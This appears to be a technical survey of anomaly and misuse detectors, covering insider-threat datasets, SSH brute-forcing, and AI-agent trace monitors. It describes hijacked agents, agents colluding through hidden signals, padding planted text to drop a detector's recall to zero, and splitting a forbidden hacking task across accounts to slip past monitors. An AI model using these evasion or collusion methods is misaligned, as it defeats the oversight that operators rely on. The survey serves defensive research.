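Real data rarely contain a known thief, so an independent red team, a group that plays the attacker, created scenarios based on past insider crimes. It added the actions to the records of real employees whose jobs fit each scenario. The PRODIGAL team learned which activity was planted only after it had produced its results. The planted activity covered 13 employees and 98 user-days in September 2012 (one user-day is one person's activity on one day), and 6 employees and 44 user-days in October. In the main scenario, three colleagues conspire by email and instant message to steal intellectual property and start their own company.

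One of the most successful detectors looked for unusual combinations of features. It treated the real records as normal and learned to distinguish them from an equal number of fake ones, made by drawing each feature separately. A fake record might therefore combine one person's printing with another's browsing. A real record that resembles the fakes is suspicious because its features do not usually occur together.

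The team scored detectors by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a detector ranks a random harmful case above a random harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The odd-combinations detector scored 0.970 in September and 0.979 in October. It relied on many weak clues. When the team removed the 29 of 83 features that varied least, the September score fell to 0.793.

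A detector with an AUC of 0.97 can still miss planted activity in practice, because an analyst starts at the top of the ranked list and has time for only part of it. The table shows how many of September's 98 planted user-days each of three detectors ranked near the top.

| Detector | AUC | In the top 50 | In the top 500 | In the top 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd combinations, compared with the user's own days | 0.970 | 2 | 3 | 72 |
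| Odd combinations, compared with all users that day | 0.863 | 2 | 20 | 57 |
| Pattern of a ringleader stealing intellectual property | 0.806 | 9 | 43 | 48 |

An analyst using the detector with the highest AUC would have to review 5,000 days to find 72 of the planted ones. At ten minutes each, the review would take 833 hours, or a month's work for five people. The detector is much better than chance, since a random 5,000 days would contain only about four planted ones, but it is still too weak to use alone. Another method ranked employees by their whole month and scored 0.981 in October. The highest-ranked of the six planted employees was 30th on its list, and the lowest was 228th.

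The ringleader detector had the lowest AUC of the three but would have been the most useful to an analyst with time for 500 cases. It looked for a scenario similar to the one the red team had planted, and ignored 33 of the 98 days because they did not fit. A sabotage detector, which looked for a different scenario, put only 4 planted days in its top 500. At the top of the list, comparing users with other users also worked better than comparing them with their own past, though one month of data is too little to show which is better in general.

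Senator and colleagues ran 484 experiments on the same two months, so luck probably raised their best scores. Later work dealt with this by combining detectors without knowing in advance which would do best. *Detecting Unknown Insider Threat Scenarios* (Young, Memory and colleagues, 2014) tested such a combination over eight months, and *Insider Threat Detection in PRODIGAL* (Goldberg, Young and colleagues, 2017) extended the test to 16 months, with 54 planted cases from 28 scenarios. The combination came within 5% of the best single detector chosen with hindsight, and it beat the detectors built for particular scenarios. But the comparison used AUC. Goldberg and colleagues concede that this measure may suit the problem poorly, because an analyst needs at least one good lead near the top of the list and can trace the rest of a plot from there.

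The tests also leave the true false positive rate unknown. Nobody had checked whether any of the 5,500 real employees were thieves, so a real thief whom the system flagged would have counted as a false alarm. Each planted case also lasted at most a month. About a third of known insider cases take longer than that, according to research that Goldberg and colleagues cite, and the PRODIGAL results provide little evidence about how well the system would detect them. The lack of longer test cases would also matter for detecting an agent that steals small amounts over a long period.

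### Scores on invented employees

Few researchers can get data from a real workplace, so many use the CERT data sets, which Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute and the company ExactData generated for ADAMS. A program simulates 500 days of log-ins, emails, web visits and file use in a large organisation, and adds a few insiders who follow a script. In one script, layoffs shrink an employee's group, and the employee grows dissatisfied, becomes less punctual and uploads company documents to Dropbox.

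Detectors are usually scored by F1, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 for a perfect detector. *Dataset and Source Code*, the project page for the newer synthetic data set ChimeraLog, reports that existing methods average an F1 of 0.99 on CERT and 0.83 on ChimeraLog.

A detector's F1 score depends partly on how many insiders the data contain. *The Cert Dataset Decade* (Jurišić and Tomičić, 2026) reviewed 131 studies and found that nearly half used version 4.2 of the CERT dataset, which has 70 insiders among 1,000 users. Fewer than a quarter used version 6.2, which has 5 insiders among 4,000 users. Suppose a detector has 80% recall and a 1% false positive rate on both versions. In version 4.2 it flags 56 insiders and about 9 harmless users, for an F1 of 0.83. In version 6.2 it flags 4 insiders and about 40 harmless users, for an F1 of 0.16. Version 6.2 is more realistic, but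 with only 5 insiders, each detection changes recall by 20 percentage points.

A larger version of the data would not solve a deeper problem, which its makers, Glasser and Lindauer (2013), describe in *Bridging the Gap*. Synthetic data can confirm that a detector finds the heaviest users of removable drives, but it cannot show that those users are more likely to be thieves, because the programmers decided what thieves do. A high score therefore shows that a detector can find the behaviour the programmers gave to thieves. They based some of the simulated behaviour on studies of people and some on their own theories, which they called plausible but had not validated.

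Newer data sets use language models to write the records. Chimera, the system behind ChimeraLog, has a language model play each simulated employee, with an assigned role and basic personality. Help Net Security's *Why a new AI tool could change how we test insider threat* (2025) presents it as an answer to the lack of variety in CERT, and adds that detectors trained on such synthetic data often fail in live networks. In *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote system logs in which 1% of messages pointed to an insider. Sonnet then detected those messages better than GPT-4o on nearly every measure. That result is hard to interpret, since Sonnet may have done better simply because it was detecting patterns it had written itself.

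Realistic records of normal behavior are easier to get for agents than for employees. A company can run its real invoice agent on copies of old invoices in a closed test system and record how it works, whereas no simulation can show how a real employee works. The attacks would still be invented, as they were in PRODIGAL. One PRODIGAL detector that monitored web activity scored 0.477 in September, slightly worse than guessing, because the planted thieves made little use of the web. It might have done well against thieves who used the web more.

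Jurišić and Tomičić also conclude that feature choice affects results more than model complexity. They find that combining session, daily and weekly views is more robust against low-and-slow activity. But few of the studies report how long detection took or how many alerts an analyst would have to read to find one insider, so even good scores are little help in deciding how many analysts to hire.

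### Password guesses from thousands of machines

Split-up attacks on log-in systems are better documented, because the attacks were real. *Low, slow, distributed SSH username brute forcing* (Haugsness, 2008) describes a server that received 216 log-in attempts in 32 hours, 138 of them from unique addresses, through SSH, a standard way of logging in to a remote computer. The attempts went through usernames in order, starting with "aaa", and never exceeded 20 an hour in total. Common defences block an address after several failures, and the attacker stayed below that limit by changing addresses.

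In *Detecting Stealthy, Distributed SSH Brute-Forcing*, Javed and Paxson (2013) looked for such attacks in records from 2005 to 2012 at the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, covering 4,364 users and 2,243 servers. They first used a simple rule to remove 7,476 crude attackers, each of which had failed to log in at least 20 times on one server within an hour without ever succeeding.

They then modelled how often legitimate users fail. After removing sources that had never logged in successfully, and some long-running automated jobs, they counted the failures in each batch of 100 log-ins. The average was 7 and the standard deviation was 4.24. If every log-in had failed independently with the same probability, the standard deviation would have been about 2.6. The actual figure is higher because some users are more careless than others, and because someone who has forgotten a password fails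 several times in a row. Javed and Paxson therefore used a beta-binomial distribution, which lets the probability of failure vary from batch to batch. Under the earlier formula for correlated instances, a correlation of only about 0.02 between log-ins would be enough to produce this much extra variation.

Next they ran a CUSUM on the number of failures per batch for the whole site, set to detect 10 extra failures per 100 log-ins. At about five batches a day, it should detect an attack of that size in roughly a day, after some 50 guesses. Counting by batch rather than by hour keeps two failures out of four log-ins on a quiet night from looking like an attack. It also raises the alarm sooner during a fast attack, which fills batches more quickly.

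The model predicted one false alarm in 3,720 batches, or about one every two years. (The paper converts this to two a year, apparently by mistake.) On records with the attacks removed, the detector raised 12 false alarms in eight years, about three times as many as the model implies. That is still a small number, but the difference shows why an operator should check a predicted false alarm rate against past data.

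An alarm is raised some time after an attack begins, so the researchers estimated when each attack started by subtracting the average detection time from the time of the alarm. They then removed the source with the most failures and checked whether the alarm would still have been raised. In about three quarters of cases it would not, which meant that a single attacker had caused it, and they excluded those cases.

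The last step was to identify the sources that had taken part. They ruled out any source that had previously logged in as the same user, and any that had logged in with a username one letter different, since both suggest a typing error. They then looked for shared targets among the remaining sources, such as the same group of servers or the same username. They did some of this by hand, which was practical because few cases remained.

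The procedure flagged 99 periods as attacks, of which 9 were false alarms. Javed and Paxson grouped the other 90 into 35 campaigns. They identified 9,306 attacking machines and wrongly flagged 37 harmless ones. Two campaigns broke in, and the laboratory had apparently never noticed one of them.

A detector that counted each source's failures on one server would have missed all 35 campaigns, partly because the crude attackers had been removed beforehand. But many sources tried a large number of servers, so a detector that added up each source's attempts across the whole laboratory could have caught a large fraction of the campaigns. The paper names only three that this second detector would also have missed. In one of them, 1,734 machines attacked five servers over about a month, each making fewer than six attempts an hour. By this count, fewer than one campaign in ten could be detected only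 with the site-wide total. An operator of agents may likewise gain most from collecting each requester's activity in one place, before adding any fleet-level statistics.

However, the count includes only campaigns detected through the site-wide total. An attacker could average about 45 guesses a day without raising an alarm, and nobody knows how many did, so recall is unknown here too.

*Mining Threat Intelligence from Billion-scale* (2020) describes a later and much larger set of attacks, with 11 billion attempts from 4.5 million addresses over 1,000 days. The data came from a honeypot, a decoy network with no legitimate users, so they cannot show how well a detector separates attackers from people who mistype their passwords. In *Fingerprinting Tooling used for SSH Compromisation Attempts*, Ghiëtte, Griffioen and Doerr proposed a different way to connect the sources, using signs of the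 software they run, because an attacker probably runs the same software on every machine. This could help a public service connect accounts that one attacker controls. It does not help inside a company's own fleet, because the harmless instances run the same software too.

The laboratory's method would transfer most directly to attacks that cause errors. An operator could count refused tool calls per 100 calls across the fleet, then look for instances that tried the same forbidden files. The method works on password guessing because nearly every guess fails. It could miss the earlier example of a database theft split over three runs, because each run may have permission for its part and so cause no extra failures.

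### Why companies seldom used anomaly detection

*Outside the Closed World* (2010), by Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson, examines why network operators used so few of the many machine-learning intrusion detectors that researchers had published. Sommer and Paxson argue that machine learning is better at recognising activity similar to what it has already seen than at finding something new, and that several features of intrusion detection make this problem worse.

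Errors matter more in intrusion detection than in product recommendation. If an online shop recommends the wrong book, the customer ignores it. A false alarm about an intrusion takes up an analyst's time, and a missed intrusion can be disastrous. With agents, false alarms should be easier to handle. A second model can compare the trace with the assigned task in seconds, and pausing an agent doesn't insult anyone, whereas investigating an employee might. Misses may do more harm, because an agent can cause a lot of damage before a person looks. Faster checks also help only if they keep up with the number of runs, and a fleet can produce far more runs than an office can produce user-days.

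Sommer and Paxson also point out that normal network traffic varies enormously, even over short periods, and they recommend using narrow detectors and measuring totals over longer periods. Javed and Paxson's detector follows that advice by tracking one fairly stable number for one kind of activity. This variation is much less of a problem for an agent with a single job, particularly if the log contains the task, because the monitor can then compare a refund run with other refund runs. It remains a serious problem for a general coding agent, whose tasks may have too little in common to form a suitable comparison group.

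The shortage of labelled attacks has eased the least. In 2010 the standard public data on network intrusions were about ten years old and partly simulated, and sixteen years later insider-threat research still depends on the CERT dataset. A company can produce as many correctly labelled examples as it likes by attacking its own agents in a test system, but they cover only attacks its testers thought of, even if the company also records the task and the agent's reasoning.

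Agents' logs help most with explaining alerts. A detector may flag a connection as unusual, but the operator needs to know whether it was an attack. Sommer and Paxson call this the semantic gap. PRODIGAL's developers also encountered it and worked on explanations for analysts in the programme's second phase. If the log contains the task, the alert can show that an agent assigned to match invoices uploaded the supplier table to an outside address, so the analyst can see immediately what is wrong.

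An agent's stated reasoning is weaker evidence than its assigned task. An agent that has followed a hidden instruction may repeat the attacker's excuse, for example that an upload is a routine backup, and a model's written reasons may not be the ones that produced its action. The task comes from outside the agent, so a hijacked agent cannot rewrite it if the operator stores it separately. But a task record explains an alert only if the harm conflicts with the task. An attacker may split an attack into parts and assign each one as an ordinary job. Each run then does its assigned task and gives an honest reason for it, and only a comparison across runs can show the combined effect.

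## Experiments that profile a single agent or a small team

Many detectors for agents judge one run at a time against a profile learned from earlier traces. *TraceAegis*, a detector from the National University of Singapore and the Chinese technology company Ant Group, learns from harmless runs alone. It needs only the tool calls, their results and their order, which a company can record at the gateway between the agent and its tools without seeing the agent's instructions or reasoning.

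### From traces to rules

Suppose a shop's agent approves refunds for damaged goods. In a normal run it reads the request, looks up the order, checks that the parcel has come back, checks a photo of the damage and pays. In some runs it checks the photo before the parcel.

The system first gives each tool a level, based on the tool's earliest position in any run, and lowers the levels until they fit all the runs. The parcel check and the photo check occur in both orders, so they get the same level, and the system treats them as interchangeable. It then splits each run into short paths with one tool per level. A refund run becomes two paths. One is request, order, parcel check, payment, and the other has the photo check in place of the parcel check.

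Next, a language model reads each path and writes a rule with one set of conditions for each tool call. The model then merges the rules from paths that use the same tools, keeping the conditions that appear in most of those rules. For example, after runs involving a torn coat and a cracked plate, the merged rule might allow a refund when the customer reports damage, the order was delivered and the photo shows the damage.

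The system splits a new run in the same way, then checks its path first. Suppose a hidden instruction in the customer's message makes the agent pay immediately after looking up the order. The system flags the run because no earlier run went directly from request to order lookup to payment. If the path is familiar, a language model checks the conditions and flags the run if, for example, the photo shows an undamaged coat.

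The second check is lenient because two sets of conditions match if at least one item in each is similar, regardless of any extra items. A refund of ten times the price could therefore pass if the learned conditions do not mention amounts. The first check is strict enough to cause false alarms. The first time a carrier loses a parcel, the agent may properly call a claims tool, but the system would flag the run because the path is new.

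### Scores on two simulated agents

The researchers built two agents to test the system. One directs patients to hospital departments based on their symptoms, and the other submits purchase requests for a car manufacturer. Each produced 1,300 harmless runs and 300 abnormal ones. Real language models made the tool calls, but the researchers invented the tasks and simulated the hospital and the manufacturer.

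Half the abnormal runs followed unfamiliar paths, for example because a user asked the hospital agent to search for sensitive files or a tool returned a malicious instruction. The other half followed familiar paths to a wrong result, such as sending a patient with back pain to psychiatry. For comparison, the researchers asked the same language models to judge runs without using a profile.

| Model | Agent | F1 without profile | F1 with profile | Harmless runs flagged with profile |
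|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | Hospital | 0.85 | 0.97 | 3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Purchasing | 0.84 | 0.93 | 7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Hospital | 0.87 | 0.95 | 8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Purchasing | 0.65 | 0.94 | 6% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Hospital | 0.67 | 0.81 | 36% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Purchasing | 0.51 | 0.74 | 22% |

The last column was calculated for this report from the paper's precision, recall and accuracy, which imply a test set of 300 harmless and 300 abnormal runs. It shows how much the system depends on the language model that writes and checks the conditions, and that the profile can add false alarms. For the purchasing agent, adding the profile raised the number of harmless runs that DeepSeek-V3 flagged from about 12 to 21, but it also helped the model find 53 more of the abnormal runs. The fleet described earlier, with 100,000 runs a day, would produce about 3,000 false alarms a day even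 at a 3% false positive rate.

Unfamiliar paths were easier to detect. On the purchasing agent, the system caught all 150 of them with every model, but only 64 to 130 of the 150 familiar paths with a wrong result. Splitting runs into short paths was the most valuable part of the design. When the researchers turned off splitting for the hospital agent, DeepSeek-V3's F1 fell from 0.97 to 0.76, because the rules mixed conditions for several departments. When they removed the conditions instead, it fell only to 0.91.

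The company test was closer to real work because it targeted a production agent that looks for software vulnerabilities in five fixed stages. In one attack, a configuration file in a public code repository made the agent write its report before it had verified its findings. The system caught 132 of 140 runs with disturbed paths. *TraceAegis* reports this as 94.3% accuracy, but it is recall, and the paper gives no false positive rate for this agent.

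None of these tests included legitimate tasks outside the agents' usual workflows. The harmless test runs came from the same generator as the runs the system learned from, so the 3% false-alarm rate for the hospital agent is weak evidence of how often the system would flag a legitimate task that is new to an agent, such as the refund agent's first claim for a lost parcel.

### New tools and new data sets

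The best evidence on unfamiliar but legitimate work comes from detectors of a different design. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) tested several on AgentDrift, which contains 12,536 synthetic runs from a Llama model. One was a sequence model, a small neural network that combines the ordered tool names with ten features such as run length. Unlike *TraceAegis*, it learns from labelled attacks as well as harmless runs.

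The sequence model's AUC was 0.936. With a threshold fixed on the training data, it caught 68% of the hijacked runs and flagged 4.5% of the others. If 2% of runs were hijacked, then in 1,000 runs it would catch about 14 of the 20 hijacked ones and raise about 44 false alarms. The false positive rate depends on which harmless runs the test includes. A simpler detector in the same study flagged 12% of ordinary harmless runs but 39% of harmless runs chosen because they are hard to tell from attacks.

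New tasks with familiar tools made no measurable difference to the sequence model's performance, but new tools made it much worse. When the researchers hid all the tool names, its AUC fell to 0.674 and its false positive rate rose from 4.5% to 74%. The model represented every unfamiliar tool with the same "unknown" symbol, which had never occurred in training, so its response to that symbol was largely arbitrary. Replacing a fifth of the tool names with the symbol during training kept the false positive rate at 7% or below, although the AUC still fell from 0.943 to 0.794. Giving an agent a new tool is therefore likely to cause false alarms even if the agent uses it properly.

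The sequence model was also easy to evade. The hijacked runs in AgentDrift tended to have short tool results, and the model had learned this pattern. Adding 1,200 characters to the attacker's planted text reduced the model's recall from 68% to zero. Abbasi and colleagues did not test whether the longer text would still hijack an agent.

The researchers then tested the detectors on recorded runs of real models in AgentDojo. None of the detectors trained on AgentDrift did better than chance. One detector converts each step into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the step's meaning. It scored 0.956 when trained on other AgentDojo tasks and 0.481 when trained on AgentDrift. Much of what the detectors learn is probably specific to how each data set was made. In AgentDojo, for example, five fixed phrases occur in nearly every hijacked run and in no harmless one.

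AlignmentCheck, a prompt released by Meta, uses no profile and transferred better between data sets. It asks a language model whether the agent's latest action pursues a goal the user did not set. It reached an AUC of 0.93 on AgentDojo. With a Llama model, it flagged 90% of hijacked runs and 17% of harmless ones. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, it flagged 88% and 4%, but its false positive rate rose to 31% on AgentDrift. Meta had evaluated the prompt on AgentDojo, which may have inflated its results there. Even so, comparing actions with the task seems to depend less on the data set than profiling tool names does.

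### Graphs and distances

A list of tool calls shows their order but not where the data went. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) turns each run into a graph in which each tool call is a point. Two calls are linked if one directly follows the other, or if text from the earlier call's result appears in the later call's request. For the refund agent, a link of the second kind could show that the account number in the payment came from the customer's message.

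The contents of the calls mattered far more than the graph. A graph network given only tool names, lengths and a code for the arguments scored an AUC of 0.64 on tasks it had not seen. It scored 0.89 when given embeddings of the arguments and results, and the best graph network reached 0.917. A simpler method that ignored the links and used the combined embeddings reached 0.975.

Zavrak also shows that testing on tasks used in training can inflate these numbers. Doing so raised the score without contents from 0.64 to 0.90, because the network learned to recognise tasks by the tools they use. Abbasi and colleagues saw no such effect in AgentDrift, where all the tasks in one field share the same tools. The detector may also have partly learned to recognise the style of one model, GLM-4-Flash, because all the attacks were aimed at it, while the harmless runs came from eight language models.

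*Skynet* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses graphs but trains only on harmless runs. It converts each run into a point in an embedding space and groups the harmless points into several typical patterns. It scores a new run by its distance to the nearest pattern, and sets the alarm threshold so that only a chosen share of the training runs would exceed it. Several patterns suit an agent that does different kinds of legitimate work, such as refunds and lost-parcel claims, because an average of the two would resemble neither. The paper reports high recall with a false positive rate below 1% on three public benchmarks. However, Abbasi and colleagues point out that the paper's harmless and anomalous runs came partly from different sources, so some of the distance may reflect the source rather than the harm.

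A profile can also include the source of each tool-call argument. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues, 2026) records whether each value came from the user, a trusted tool or an untrusted one, and compares the pattern with past legitimate runs. It settles doubtful cases with a list of approved values and then a language model. The system blocked 94.3% of successful injections on two benchmarks and allowed 95.1% of harmless runs. The 4.9% of harmless runs it blocked matter more than false alarms in a system that only raises alerts, because a blocked task, such as a customer's refund, has to wait until someone intervenes.

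| Work | What the detector compares | Where the harmless runs came from | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *TraceAegis*, with DeepSeek-V3 | Paths and conditions | Real models, invented tasks | F1 of 0.93 to 0.97, 3% to 7% false positives |
| Abbasi and colleagues | Sequence of tools | Synthetic runs | AUC of 0.94, 4.5% false positives |
| Zavrak | Graph with contents | Real models, test tasks | AUC of 0.92, or 0.975 without the links |
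| Zhang and colleagues | Distance from typical graphs | Published agent runs | Below 1% false positives |
| Sequeira and colleagues | Source of each argument | Benchmark runs | 94% of injections blocked, 5% of harmless runs stopped |

The methods in the table can't be ranked against each other because each row uses different data. In the eleven evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited, including *TraceAegis* and *Skynet*, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test runs, and only one evaluation included attackers who adapt to the detector. The methods also differ in speed, which could matter to an operator who wants to check every tool call before it runs. *Trajectory Guard* (2026), which uses a small sequence model, reports a delay of 32 milliseconds, compared with 556 to 734 milliseconds for a language model acting as judge.

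### Agents that collude

In a small team, the harm may come from agents colluding. Suppose five agents discuss which supplier should get a contract, and two of them have secretly agreed to push an unsuitable one. Their messages may contain only plausible arguments.

Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, instead examine activations, the large sets of numbers a model computes while it reads and writes. They trained a probe, a small classifier, to distinguish the activations of colluding agents from those of honest ones. The probe scores every agent in the team, and the monitor combines the scores, for instance by taking the highest or by contrasting the top two with the rest. Like the higher-criticism test described earlier, these rules look for a few unusual members in a group.

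Their benchmark, NARCBench, has 50 committee scenarios for training the probes and other kinds of task for testing them. In one test, agents playing blackjack secretly share the card count through signals in their public messages. On each of four open-weight models, the best way of combining the scores reached an AUC of 0.99 to 1.00 on this game. Claude Sonnet, given the transcripts and some examples of collusion, caught 11 of 20 colluding runs. But no single way of combining scores was best in every case, and an operator would have to choose one without knowing which would work best.

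In the training data, every colluding agent had been instructed to collude and no honest agent had, so a probe could succeed by detecting the instruction. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, tested this by adding agents that received the instruction and refused it. They ran 2,500 discussions among three to eight copies of Qwen3-14B, using the NARCBench scenarios. The published type of probe could not tell colluders from refusers (AUC 0.46).

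They also rebuilt AcMAS, a detector that is closer to a behavioural baseline because it flags agents whose activations differ from those of normal agents. It flagged 88% of colluders, 85% of refusers and 76% of agents that had a private channel and used it honestly. In a sense it worked correctly, since an unusual instruction does make an agent's internal state unusual, but it did not show what the agent had decided to do.

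When Mohsin and Rahman trained a probe with the refusers as harmless examples, it caught 86% of collusion attempts before the vote, with a 1% false positive rate. Most of that success still came from the instruction. When they removed it from the model's input, the AUC for telling colluders from refusers fell from 1.00 to 0.61. Another probe, trained on agents that were free to join or refuse, had an AUC of 0.73 without the instruction but caught only 45% of the attempts in the main test.

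A company can read the instructions it gives its own agents, so it hardly needs a probe to find them. Probes would be more useful for detecting collusion that agents weren't instructed to engage in, but results there are mixed. Mohsin and Rahman trained the goal of colluding into some agents' weights, without any instruction, and their probes identified these agents with an AUC of 0.995. Rose and colleagues tested environments where collusion arose by itself, and their probes transferred only partly.

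Reading the conversation is not an adequate substitute for probes. In 57% of Mohsin and Rahman's collusion attempts, no colluder argued publicly for their chosen option before the vote. A detector given every agent's public position in every round caught 5% of attempts at a 1% false positive rate. After the vote, a rule that looked for votes for the colluders' option scored an AUC of 0.99, but that may be too late to prevent harm. Probes, however, need the model's activations, which an operator has only if it runs the model itself. A company that rents a model over the internet depends on the supplier for them.

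### Model updates and new agents

These tests show little about what happens to a profile when the model changes. Abbasi and colleagues' detectors failed on runs by other models, but the tools, tasks and attacks had changed too. A probe is likely to be especially fragile because it reads the activations of one particular model. A profile of tool calls could still work if the new model uses the tools in the same order, but a model that checks the photo twice or skips a step creates new paths.

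Before an update, an operator can measure this by running the new model on a few hundred old tasks in a closed test system and counting the runs that the old profile flags. If the share of the refund agent's runs that are flagged rises from 3% to 20%, a person can inspect the new paths and decide which to accept. That decision matters in *TraceAegis* because new data can add relationships between tools but never invalidate old ones. A path learned by mistake, or used only by the old model, stays in the profile unless someone removes it. A rolling baseline would drop that path, but it might also accept harmful behavior that develops gradually.

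The amount of history a new agent needs depends on how varied its work is. *TraceAegis* had 1,300 harmless runs for each agent, of which about 1,000 seem to have been available for learning, but it does not report how the scores change with fewer. The Good–Turing estimate from statistics offers a rough guide. If 30 of an agent's first 1,000 runs each followed a path unique to that run, about 3% of its future runs will follow a path not yet seen. A detector that flags every new path would have a false positive rate of about 3% from novelty alone. The operator can recalculate this figure every week and turn on the alarms when it is low enough.

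Copies of an agent can pool their history. The 200 invoice agents would collect 1,000 runs in five nights, even though no single agent lasts more than one night. The operator has to provide storage for this history, because agent frameworks lacked it as of April 2026. If a coding agent's tasks vary too much for a baseline, comparing its actions with its assigned task is probably the better check.

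### Harm that fits the profile

A run can pass every check and still be part of a theft. Suppose fraudsters open 300 customer accounts, order a coat on each, return a parcel containing a brick, and submit a photo of a torn sleeve. In each run, the refund agent reads the request, looks up the order, confirms that a parcel came back, sees the damage in the photo and pays. Each run follows the usual steps and meets the conditions, and the agent does what the shop asked. Lowering the anomaly threshold would not help, because nothing distinguishes these runs from honest refunds.

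*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* reviewed 116 papers and found no benchmark for threats that, like this fraud, build up across sessions. A high score for a single-run detector is therefore no evidence that it would catch the fraud. The shop might notice it by checking the total refunded for coats, by seeing that 300 new accounts share a few addresses, or by using a detector that compares separate runs.

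## Experiments that look across many runs for a task split into parts

Comparing separate runs is hardest in live traffic, where a service must decide within seconds whether to answer a request, and the evidence may be in accounts with no visible connection. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built a monitor for this setting in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*. It is designed to stop attacks in which one agent knows the whole forbidden hacking task and gives small pieces of it to agents under other accounts, describing each piece as ordinary engineering work. Attackers divided their work in a similar way in an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025.

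The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b solved none of ten difficult security exercises alone, but it solved 37% to 40% of them when it split them into pieces and delegated those to a stronger model, GPT-5.2. An ordinary monitor, which reads one conversation at a time, caught almost every attack that stayed inside one conversation, but only about 20% of those divided among accounts.

### Matching each request to a cluster

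Suppose three accounts each ask for one part of the database theft described earlier: a list of tables, an export script and a connection to an outside server. An ordinary monitor first scores each request for suspicion between 0 and 1, perhaps giving them 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, which are all too low for a refusal. The new monitor then computes an embedding of each conversation and compares it with the centres of its clusters, which are groups of similar past conversations from all accounts. It adds the conversation to the nearest cluster, whose centre moves slightly towards it, or starts a new cluster if no centre is close enough.

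Each cluster keeps its most suspicious entries, without duplicates. The monitor adds up the highest few scores and calls a second language model if the total passes a threshold and enough entries are individually suspicious. It also calls this model when the current request is suspicious but falls just short of an outright refusal. The second model reads the request alongside the cluster's most suspicious entries and decides whether to allow it. It is instructed to treat matching evidence from several sessions as much stronger than repetition within one. If the three requests in the example land in the same cluster, their scores add up to 1.2, and the second model can read all three parts of the theft together.

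Comparing a request with cluster centres takes much less computation than comparing it with every past conversation, because there are far fewer centres. If each embedding has 1,000 numbers and the service has stored a million conversations, comparing a new request with all of them takes a billion multiplications, while comparing it with the centres of 5,000 clusters takes 5 million. Rebuilding the clusters after every request would mean comparing every conversation with all the others, which takes about a million times as long as doing so for one conversation.

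For M clusters and embeddings of length d, the cost of one request is roughly

c + dM + M log M + qC

where c is the cost of the ordinary monitor, M log M is the cost of ranking the clusters, and C is the cost of the second model. The value of q is 1 if the monitor calls the second model and 0 if it does not. C pays for a language model to read several conversations, so the design is practical only if q is nearly always 0. In the experiments, about 99% of requests took little longer than they would have with the ordinary monitor alone.

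### Results in simulated traffic

Brown and colleagues inserted the attackers' conversations at random among records of coding agents and web assistants, with 10 or 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one. They used 50 attack tasks and drew a new set of harmless conversations five times. Both monitors used GPT-4.1-mini. They counted a campaign, meaning all the conversations that serve one attack, as caught if the monitor refused any harmful request in it.

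| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | With clusters | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 10 | One conversation at a time | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100 | With clusters | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | With clusters, more sensitive setting | 85.0% | 4.30% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time, same recall | 85.0% | 9.01% |

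The clusters clearly help. The paper reports that their advantage narrows as the background grows very large, although in this table the gap is about the same at 100 to 1 as at 10 to 1. The share of harmless conversations refused at high recall changes more. Catching 85% of campaigns means refusing about 3% of harmless conversations at 10 to 1 and 4.3% at 100 to 1. One likely reason is that when a cluster has more harmless members, more of them look suspicious by chance. Higher criticism adjusts for the size of the group, but a fixed threshold on the sum of the top few scores does not.

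Each false positive here means a customer is refused. At the setting with a 1.47% false positive rate, a service with a million harmless conversations a day would wrongly refuse 14,700 of them.

Counting a campaign as caught after one refusal can also overstate how well both monitors work, because an attacker can try again from another account. This way of counting probably explains part of why the ordinary monitor caught 75% here but 20% in the first test.

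At 100 to 1, the monitor with clusters also had a shorter time to detection, 25.4 harmful steps compared with 37.2 for the ordinary monitor. Missed campaigns count at their full length, so some of the improvement comes from catching more campaigns (85.0% against 68.3%) rather than catching the same ones sooner. Even with clusters, some campaigns complete two dozen harmful steps before the first refusal.

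### Two months of attacks by testers

Six testers, including some of the paper's authors, attacked successive versions of the monitor for two months. They made more than 100,000 attempts in 2,985 sessions under 1,159 user IDs, with access to suspicion scores and cluster assignments that a real attacker could not see. They found two weaknesses. Pieces of one attack could end up in several neighbouring clusters, which delayed the second model's review. Ambiguous entries could also stay in a cluster's memory too long and cause false positives. The final version therefore considers a set of related clusters together, removes duplicates and shows the second model only the most suspicious entries.

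The monitor caught 528 of the 644 sessions (82%) in which testers tried to mislead the second model with planted text, and all 29 in which they split a task within one conversation. To the researchers' surprise, it also helped against ordinary attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules, because testers reused variants of the same attempt in different sessions. The monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up across sessions. Within a single conversation, the flagging rate levelled off after the first few thousand tokens (words or parts of words).

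These testers each made thousands of attempts, which left much more repetition to find than an attacker who needs only a few attempts would leave. Brown and colleagues concede that someone who works hard to disguise the pieces can still complete part of a task.

### What a monitor has to remember

Earlier monitors also had a memory, but only of one conversation or one account. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) describes the sequential monitor that Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues published in 2025. It rereads a conversation after each message and judges whether the tasks so far, taken together, serve a harmful purpose. An attacker can avoid it by starting a new conversation.

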